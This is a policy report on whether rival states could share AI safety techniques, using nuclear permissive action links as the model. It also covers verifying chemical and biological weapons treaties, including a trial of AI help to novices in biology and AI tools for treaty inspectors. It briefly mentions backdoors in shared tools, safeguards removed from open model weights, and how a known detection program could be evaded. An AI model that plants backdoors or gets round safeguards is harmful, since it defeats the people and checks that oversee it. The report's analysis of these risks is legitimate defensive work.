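When China asked for help with PALs in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about weapon design. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, The New York Times reported in 2007, but officials decided against sharing PALs. American lawyers saw legal obstacles, and the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

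The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains this pattern in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia and China, among others. He finds that the technology's complexity matters as well as the politics. A government can explain a simple device in a speech or a diagram, but sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by working on a system and can't fully write down. Engineers from both sides have to work together for a long time to transfer this knowledge, and each side risks exposing secrets. Hatz summarises the finding as showing that complex safety technologies require both robust technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

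By the 1990s a PAL was part of the weapon's electronics, so an American engineer could hardly have advised on fitting one to a Chinese warhead without learning how the warhead worked and revealing something about American ones. Trust was growing between American and Russian laboratories, whose directors began visiting each other in 1992. Their scientists then worked together for years on securing Russian nuclear material, and in 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging information about warhead safety and security.

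American and Chinese laboratories began something similar. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for over a decade, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear security and was eager to learn. Contacts between the weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Civil cooperation lasted longer, and in 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI held an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts at the centre in July 2026.

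Ding's explanation is persuasive for PALs, though a handful of cases can't fully separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. The Soviet Union received a simple idea in 1962 and China asked about a complicated device three decades later, but the two countries also had very different relations with Washington. For AI, his finding suggests starting with techniques that a government can write down. Hatz applies it to proposals for "permissive action links for AI". A lock that stops a model from performing a dangerous function without authorisation would probably depend on chips and software far more complex than a combination lock, so rivals would find it harder to share.

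### What sharing would do for the rival's forces

Nuclear planners want a weapon to work whenever the leader orders its use and never otherwise. A permissive action link (PAL), which locks a weapon until a code is entered, helps prevent unauthorised use but makes the weapon slightly less reliable, since a lost code could block a genuine order. A rival that installs one gains almost no fighting strength. Many AI safety techniques help with both goals, so sharing them could strengthen a rival's forces. For example, software that better distinguishes missiles from clutter would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also make a missile defence system more effective.

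The table sorts the main candidates by this test.

| What a state could share | Would it strengthen the rival's forces? | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| General test methods, such as how to design independent trials and report uncertainty | Very little | Publish them |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance in a test | Yes, directly | Keep them back |
| Reports of past failures | Little, but they may reveal a weakness to attack | Report the cause after repairing the fault |
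| Ways to stop theft of model weights | Somewhat, because they also protect military models | Agree on standards and let each side build its own protection |
| Protection of command networks against intrusion | Yes, because the network becomes harder to disable in war | Share general designs, not the details of what a defender can detect |
| Safeguards in commercial models against WMD misuse | Little, if the state has its own weapons experts | Share methods and overall results, not dangerous test questions |

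Bucknall and colleagues use a broader test, asking whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool. They conclude that research on verification and written protocols is less risky to share than evaluation methods or common infrastructure. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking doesn't show where sharing would prevent the most accidents.

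The table lists test methods in two rows because some of them also improve the model. To find the worst a model could do, evaluators have to bring out its full ability. One technique they used was telling models to "think step by step". This significantly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' instructions. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a precise test of a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a score to aim for. Neither problem arises with the statistics of testing. If the Chinese military learned why 3,000 repetitive trials may give less evidence than 200 independent ones, it could test its warning software more reliably, but the lesson would not improve the software itself. Rivals could also share programs that run tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's open-source *Inspect*, and each side could supply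 its own questions.

Failure reports also vary in how dangerous they are to share. If Moscow had told Washington that sunlight on clouds caused its 1983 false alarm, American engineers could have checked their own satellites, and the information would have been of little use for an attack. A report that a certain kind of decoy makes a model overlook real missiles would be far more dangerous to share, at least until the owner had fixed the fault. States would also need to agree on what to report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident as the foundation, because existing public databases rely on news articles and so omit failures that never become public.

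Cryptography offers a useful precedent for securing model weights. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the enemy knows how they work and lacks only the key, so rival countries have been able to develop international encryption standards together while building their own equipment. Bucknall and colleagues propose the same division for weights, with common technical standards but confidential security measures at each developer. An intelligence agency might object that better security would also stop it from stealing the rival's models. Its government would have to weigh that loss against the danger of a terrorist group obtaining those models. No security standard would help once a developer has released a model's weights.

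The hardest decision is whether to help a rival protect its command networks. If the United States planned to disable Chinese command networks in a war, helping China defend them would undermine the plan. But a government that fears losing contact with its missiles has a reason to fire early, so better defences could make both countries safer in a crisis. Which effect matters more depends on whether a state expects to gain from striking first. Some protections are easier to share than others. A one-way data link works even if an attacker has its blueprint, but an attacker who knew which activity an intrusion detector flags could evade the detector.

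The two governments' interests overlap most on commercial safeguards against WMD misuse, since neither wants a private group to make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Developers could compare how often their safeguards fail and how they measure those failures. They would have to withhold the test questions that contain weapons information, and any details that would help users get around the safeguards.

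### What Washington and Beijing have offered

The American offers began with protecting models. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he added that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. In September both governments stated a looser purpose for their new dialogue, using the same words, "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

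Bessent was more specific on 10 November. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said he expected the two sides to share their methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to compare ways of keeping human judgment in charge of AI. The Straits Times and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) both carry the passage. In the same speech, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

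The word "expect" falls short of an agreement, and no document sets out what either side would hand over. Testing "before their release" also suggests commercial models, since a military doesn't release its warning software. The exchange could therefore succeed without covering nuclear command. The remark about human judgment might go beyond commercial models, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described ten days later appeared in no written statement.

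The risk of such an exchange depends on its form. If officials compare written procedures, they are sharing protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier areas for cooperation. Joint tests of a model would be much riskier, because each side's experts might need privileged access to the other's model and equipment.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reports. Bessent told CNBC that week that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Beijing argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. The high trust that Ding sets as a condition plainly doesn't exist, which is a reason to begin with methods simple enough to write down.

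Private contacts are stronger. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. General test methods can already spread through such collaboration without an agreement between governments.

### Could help make matters worse?

Critics of sharing worry that a rival with safer AI will use more of it. If a shared technique halved the false alarms from each copy of a warning program, but the rival then installed the program at three times as many stations, total false alarms would rise by half. Officials had a similar concern about permissive action links (PALs), since a country that stores its warheads apart from their missiles might feel free to keep the weapons assembled once each had a lock.

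The usual reply to the objection that sharing safety technology encourages a rival to deploy AI is that the rival will deploy it anyway. There is some support for this in China's case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If it would install the same software with or without American help, the help reduces the risk. The objection is stronger where poor reliability is the only thing holding a military back. A state could then share the means to find faults but not the means to fix them, because a good test can persuade a general not to use a system.

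Sharing can also expose weaknesses, as the failure of the later PAL transfers showed, because it reveals what the state asking for help lacks and what the state giving it relies on. Governments can avoid much of this by discussing hypothetical scenarios. Liao says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officers could write some together, run them on their own systems and keep the results secret. Each side would then have tested its software against situations its own engineers had not thought of.

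Backdoors are a more practical problem, and Pakistan's suspicion of American locks would apply even more to software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. The receiving state could also build its own version from a published design, as the Soviet Union did with locks. This would take longer, but the receiving state's military is more likely to trust the result.

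### Having a lock and using it

After McNaughton's speech, the United States still could not tell whether any particular Soviet weapon had a lock. Even a close ally may decline a protection available to it. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs had no PALs, and that until 1998 crews armed them with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. Installed locks may also provide little protection. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

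The same gap exists for AI. If American officials explain how to test a warning model, their Chinese counterparts may run the tests, skip them, or run them and install a model that failed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding on military decisions. An exchange of testing practices creates no obligation to comply with, so there would be nothing to monitor. A state should therefore share only what would still be worth sharing if the rival never used it, or used it in secret.

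Sharing can make later verification easier, though. If both sides build a one-way link or a checkpoint program to the same published design, inspectors can compare what each side built with that design. Rivals can also develop the inspection equipment together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. The scientists were testing ways to verify a treaty limiting the size of underground explosions, which the two countries had signed in 1974 and which entered into force in 1990.

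## Chemical and biological weapons

Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, so governments don't have to agree on who may decide to use them. Verifiers instead have to find out whether anyone is making them. AI matters if it makes these weapons easier to produce or their production harder to detect. Verifiers would need to check laboratories, chemical plants and commercial AI services, nearly all of which do legitimate work.

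### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a November 2026 report by the Russian news agency TASS. The convention's ban covers even toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet, because it applies to any toxic chemical unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as making medicines, and in an amount that fits that purpose.

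The convention also lists specific chemicals in three schedules, because inspectors need something narrower to work with. The first schedule contains chemical weapons and closely related chemicals that have almost no other use. The other two contain chemicals that industry also uses, some in large quantities. Each year governments declare which plants make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and how much of these chemicals they import and export. They also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of their equipment could make weapons instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's body in The Hague, checks the declarations and sends inspectors.

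Before the pandemic the OPCW made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. At that rate inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, though they visit plants with the most dangerous chemicals far more often. They compare a site's records with its equipment and stocks, and may take samples. Their analysis software can be set to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which protects a company's trade secrets much as an information barrier protects a warhead design.

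Routine visits go only to declared sites. A government that suspects a hidden one can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including a military base, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The team can arrive in the country at 12 hours' notice, though several days may pass before it gets inside the site.

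No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did so might reveal the source of its suspicions, and the accused state would get a clean report if inspectors found nothing. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. OPCW staff can't start an inspection themselves. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded members that only states can start an investigation, even when there are credible allegations of chemical attacks. The organisation has investigated reported attacks, notably in Syria, where it could use witness accounts and chemical traces, but secret production leaves much less evidence.

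AI could widen the gap between what the Chemical Weapons Convention bans and what its inspectors look for. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how an American drug-discovery company's software took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents and many were new. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be stable, possible to manufacture or as poisonous as predicted. But a plant making a small amount of a chemical that isn't on the treaty's lists may have nothing to declare, and states are slow to amend those lists. They added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, decades after Soviet chemists developed them and a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

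### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and nearly every country belongs to it, but it gives nobody the right to inspect anything. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls it essentially a "gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union joined and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how big it was mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

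In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

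Even the Nitze standard, which doesn't require catching every determined cheat, is hard to meet for biological weapons. As Fluegel explains, the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which is being made. Inspectors also can't account for microbes by quantity, as the IAEA does when it compares the plutonium entering a plant with the plutonium leaving it, because microbes multiply. A laboratory could destroy its stock before a visit and grow it again from a small sample.

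Without inspectors, disputes rest on governments' competing claims. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and called a consultative meeting under the treaty. According to the American account published by HSToday, the Russian delegation circulated its conclusions before the American and Ukrainian delegations had begun their presentations. The meeting did not resolve the dispute, so Russia asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour.

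The US State Department's 2025 report on arms control compliance said that China's military was using AI in biological research with potential military applications, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The accusation is hard to test because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

### How much AI helps beginners

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the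 internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

The participants attempted five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was a harmless one commonly used in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. The staff who scored the samples did not know which participants had used an AI model.

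Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work, however. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

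The result for the core sequence is weak evidence by itself, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome.

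It is also unclear what held the AI group back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching someone perform them. But the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a news digest from November 2026. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, newer models may already have removed much of it, whereas a lack of hands-on skill would take longer to overcome.

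Experiments that score written answers have found larger gains for novices than this trial did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models have improved and users are getting better at working with them. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is publicly known. Such trials are slow to organise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers release new models much faster than that.

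Developers' own assessments appear sooner. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model could speed up work that experts already understand without enabling them to create something new. But Anthropic set the threshold and decided whether its own product had crossed it. According to a July edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called this the first external review of its kind.

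### Why states are a different case

A trial with novices provides very little evidence about state programmes. Governments can hire trained scientists and give them years to work, and Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Experts also use models differently because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why trained researchers have reported more success with AI than the novices had.

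The Soviet programme succeeded without AI, so a capable state doesn't need AI to make these weapons. But AI may reduce the time and number of people required. A smaller staff could make a programme harder to detect, because there would be fewer potential defectors among 50 employees than among 5,000.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about chemistry. It is the final report of a working group of 15 experts from 14 countries that met throughout 2025. The group expects automated laboratories to spread from advanced research into commercial use. Because these laboratories need less hands-on expertise and can be run remotely, they could change the signs that analysts look for.

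### Where governments could intervene

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides prevention into four areas: general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological tools, and the screening of DNA orders together with laboratory regulation. Governments can check some of these abroad, but most checks would miss a military programme.

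| Point of control | What a government could verify abroad | Would this cover a military programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised models and data | Whether a public tool or database checks who its users are | No, because a military can keep its own data and train its own models |
| Safeguards in general models | Whether the public version refuses dangerous requests | No, because a military can use a version without safeguards |
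| Screening of DNA orders | Whether suppliers stop agreed test orders | No, if the state makes its own DNA |
| Chemical plants and laboratories | Declared activity, through the OPCW; suspected sites, through challenge inspections | Yes, though no state has used a challenge inspection |
| Biological laboratories | What the state reports, and what it chooses to show visitors | Only as far as the state allows |

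Specialised models learn mainly from genetic sequences, protein structures or chemical reactions rather than ordinary text. Some developers leave out risky data. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Database owners could also restrict dangerous data to registered researchers, and a foreign government could test whether they enforce that rule by having someone apply for access. In chemistry, the OPCW group wants the organisation to keep a list of companies that offer software for planning how to make chemicals, with special attention to software that anyone can use without an identity check. These measures work only while the data and models are hard to obtain elsewhere.

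General models are the easiest to check from abroad. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers that block such requests, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A foreign government can test the public version without the developer's permission or access to the weights. The results apply only to that version, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The novice trial, which was legitimate research, used commercial models without safety classifiers. A government could secretly ask its own companies for similar models.

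Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. In many countries this screening is voluntary. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a Homeland Security News Wire summary of a *Science* article. AI design software makes the comparison harder because it can alter a protein until the DNA that encodes it no longer resembles anything in the database. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening programs had missed many redesigned versions of known toxins. Updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

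Governments could agree to send harmless test orders to each other's DNA suppliers and compare how many the suppliers stop. The tests would need to cover nearly every supplier, because if one in ten did not screen orders, a careful buyer who knew which ones would use them. A state programme could avoid supplier screening by buying a machine that makes DNA.

Commercial laboratories that run experiments ordered over the internet could screen their customers as DNA suppliers do. Automation may even help inspectors, because robots log what they make. An owner can alter the log, but would then have to make it match the purchases, waste and samples.

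Inspection is the only one of these controls that could reach a military programme directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, and OPCW inspectors visit the facilities that make them. For biology, states only exchange annual reports, which are supposed to cover biodefence programmes, and no inspectors check whether the reports are true.

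In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) of the Center for European Policy Analysis calls proposals for a treaty against AI-assisted biological weapons "disconnected from reality". His case is strong for secret state programmes, because safeguards and DNA order screening would not affect them and nobody can inspect their biological laboratories. An agreement on commercial services is more promising, because rival governments can test each other's public models and DNA suppliers without entering a military site.

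### AI as an inspector

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol and resisted similar ideas ever since. Fluegel reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

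The United States did little to develop the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that the proposal took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no fact sheet followed. The United States submitted no working paper on it to the treaty meetings that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as one of the topics.

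DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag problematic research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate an attack, and screen DNA orders. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not explain how or mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech. Most of his suggestions would be useful without a new treaty, but none of them would enable one government to determine whether another was running a secret weapons programme.

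The wider talks were also struggling. A working group on strengthening the convention ended its December 2025 session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of the parties then lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. The working group's draft included a proposal for a new group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

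By the end of the August 2026 session, the working group had five negotiating days left. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review science and technology, while states remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and expertise. CBW Events lists the last session for 7–11 December and the annual meeting for 14–16 December. It is unclear whether either meeting produced an agreement. The United States does not appear to have published a design for the AI system.

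Fluegel argued that diplomats should treat Trump's speech as a political opening and worry less about the technical details. He also warned that the opening would not last, and he seems to have been right.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the treaty's members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. For example, a program could compare a country's annual report with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images.

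Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories with suitable equipment, and five of them do illegal weapons work. A program that flags 90 per cent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag about 204 laboratories, of which only four or five would be guilty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could visit the suspicious sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so about 200 innocent laboratories would remain under suspicion and the guilty ones could hide among them.

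### Reading declarations

The OPCW's plans are more modest and more practical, because the organisation already has information that it struggles to use. About 90 states send it declarations in six languages, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, and some declarations are handwritten. Staff have to type in all the non-standard data.

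The OPCW group recommends a system that would turn declarations into searchable text, translate them and extract the figures, so that staff could look for mismatches more easily. If one country declares that it sold 100 tonnes of a listed chemical to another, and the buyer declares 60, someone should ask about the other 40. An ordinary spreadsheet can find that difference, so AI would mainly help by getting the figures into it.

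The group took many of its ideas from the IAEA, which is developing AI tools to process the reports it receives under nuclear safeguards. The agency runs them on computers not connected to outside networks, and people make all the decisions. The software preserves each document exactly as the state submitted it, including any mistakes, and gives a confidence score that helps staff find doubtful passages. Preserving mistakes protects evidence, because a program that treated "60" as a typing error and changed it to "100" would erase the mismatch that an inspector needed to see.

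The OPCW group would begin with a small AI pilot under close human supervision. It proposes broader uses too, such as searching satellite images before a mission and helping detectors identify chemicals. It also recommends using AI to find possible new ways to make known chemical weapons, so that the OPCW can prepare for them. The results could also help a weapons maker, so the organisation would have to guard them as carefully as any state's secrets.

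The working group met in Shanghai and The Hague with American and European funding, so rivals can cooperate on this kind of tool. In November 2026 the OPCW's members met to consider its programme and budget for 2027. It is unclear whether they funded the declaration system.

### Inspecting the inspector

An accused state will ask who built the program that flagged it. China might suspect an American program of overlooking American laboratories, and the United States would suspect a Chinese program of overlooking Chinese ones. Developers could introduce this bias through their choice of training data, without openly altering the program.

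A tool can also be unintentionally unfair. A program that searches published research will find more to question in countries that publish a lot, so a secretive state might look less suspicious because it publishes less. At the Geneva event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that AI verification works and keeps the parties' confidence. According to The Trench, the American speakers sidestepped the questions.

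The parties could test the tool with planted errors. Suppose each country contributes 50 realistic declarations, each with a known mistake, and the tool catches 45 of the mistakes from most countries but only 30 from one. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The cause could be sabotage, but the tool might also process that country's language poorly, and the OPCW group notes that translating chemical names is especially difficult. The parties would have to investigate the cause before using the tool, and repeat the test after every update.

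They would also need to confirm that the version in use is the one they tested, for example by comparing hashes. Every finding should be traceable to the original documents, so that an analyst from any country can reach the same conclusion without the software. The OPCW group asks for an audit trail that shows whether a mistake came from the program or from the person reviewing its output, and wants members to know how the organisation uses AI. These rules would slow the work, but an accusation based solely on a program's score would persuade only people who already believed it.

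Full openness would create another problem, because a state with a copy of the program could adjust a false declaration until nothing triggered a flag. Tax authorities face the same difficulty, and they usually publish the rules but keep secret how they choose whom to audit. A treaty body could likewise publish the tool's design and test results but keep secret which comparisons it runs in a given year. The parties would then have to trust the people who choose the comparisons.

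## Who would inspect, who would enforce, and whether states would agree

Even if every party trusts a verification tool, some organisation must send inspectors to use it and decide what the results mean. In nuclear command, that organisation would be dealing with the states best able to ignore it. Two or three powers could run it, or all the members of a treaty, or an agency with its own staff.

### Possible homes

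| Home | Who could block it | Nuclear-armed states left out | Access it might obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | Either government | Seven, including Russia | Visits to each other's agreed sites, if China accepts inspections |
| China, Russia and the United States | Any of the three | Britain, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | The same, but each state opens its sites to two rivals |
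| The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises | Any of the five | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Shared definitions and declarations; the group has never run inspections |
| A treaty open to all | Any party, if negotiators need consensus; otherwise nobody, but states can stay out | Perhaps all nine | Whatever its members accept, and nothing in states outside it |
| A wider mandate for the IAEA | More than a third of its members, if its statute has to change; each inspected state | North Korea, which left the agency in 1994 | Mostly civilian sites now; command sites only by separate agreement |
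| A new agency | Any state whose membership the founders make a condition | Those that refuse to join | Sites whose owners consent |

Two governments could inspect each other without any agency, as Washington and Moscow did under New START. China and the United States have an AI dialogue to build on, but Donald Trump has shown little wish to extend it. Before the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that China's position was the same. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

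The incident channel might at least provide some of the staff an inspectorate would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably require dedicated technical people, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. However, their experience would be with commercial models rather than military command posts.

An agreement between the United States and China would omit Russia, whose Perimeter system comes closer to automatic retaliation than any other publicly known system. In Shenzhen, Trump called the three powers "uniquely positioned to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) also reports that the meeting made smaller countries fear that the three leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. Inspections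 would also be harder to arrange, because Washington would have to assume that whatever a Chinese inspector learned might reach Moscow.

Russia has said it prefers talks among the nuclear-weapon states. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have met on NPT matters since 2009 and published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. An agreed definition of human control would suit that format. The definition would not cover India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes. But every January since 1992, those two countries have exchanged lists of nuclear installations that they have promised not to attack, and they could add a rule on launch orders to that arrangement without waiting for the five.

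The IAEA has inspectors, laboratories and long experience in handling states' secrets, and eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are members. Between 1996 and 2002, the agency, Russia and the United States developed ways to monitor plutonium from dismantled warheads using information barriers, though the governments never used them. But command software is very different from nuclear material, so members might have to amend the agency's statute. That could take decades, since an amendment they approved in 1999 to enlarge the agency's board had still not taken effect a quarter of a century later.

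The founders of a new agency to inspect military command systems would have to decide which countries' membership is essential. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The treaty's preparatory commission already runs a worldwide sensor network, which detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests from outside the country. But its inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The new agency would have no such sensors to rely on if its inspectors were kept out.

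The UN's new AI bodies are not an alternative, because the General Assembly limited both its 40-member scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military uses (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

On balance, an agreement between a few states has the best chance of getting inspectors into a site. A government is more likely to open a building to one rival that must open one in return than to an organisation of well over a hundred states that have nothing comparable to show.

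### What a national law can promise

A government can bind its own officials without any of these bodies. The US Congress's 2024 endorsement of "positive human actions" is a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, one of the annual laws that set military policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

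For conventional weapons, Congress has mainly asked for information. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify its oversight committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

A spending ban would reassure Beijing more than a statement of policy would. Officials who violated it would be breaking the law, and auditors and congressional staff would have a reason to look for breaches. Chinese analysts could read the text and follow the hearings. But they could not read the classified parts of the budget, and Congress could repeal the ban the next year. A president might also claim that Congress has no power to restrict how he commands nuclear forces.

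Domestic law can even withdraw inspection rights that a treaty grants. The law Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection he judged a threat to national security.

A law reassures foreigners more when people inside the country can enforce it against their own government. A Chinese law would probably reassure Americans less, because China's courts and press cannot hold the party leadership to it.

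Weapons reviews have a similar weakness. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would violate international law, and the United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish the results. When Britain and France ratified the protocol, they declared that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons. Lawyers could also argue that a program that ranks options for a leader is not a weapon. Governments could still compare the questions their reviewers ask about human control, since that would reveal little about any particular system.

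### The talks on military AI

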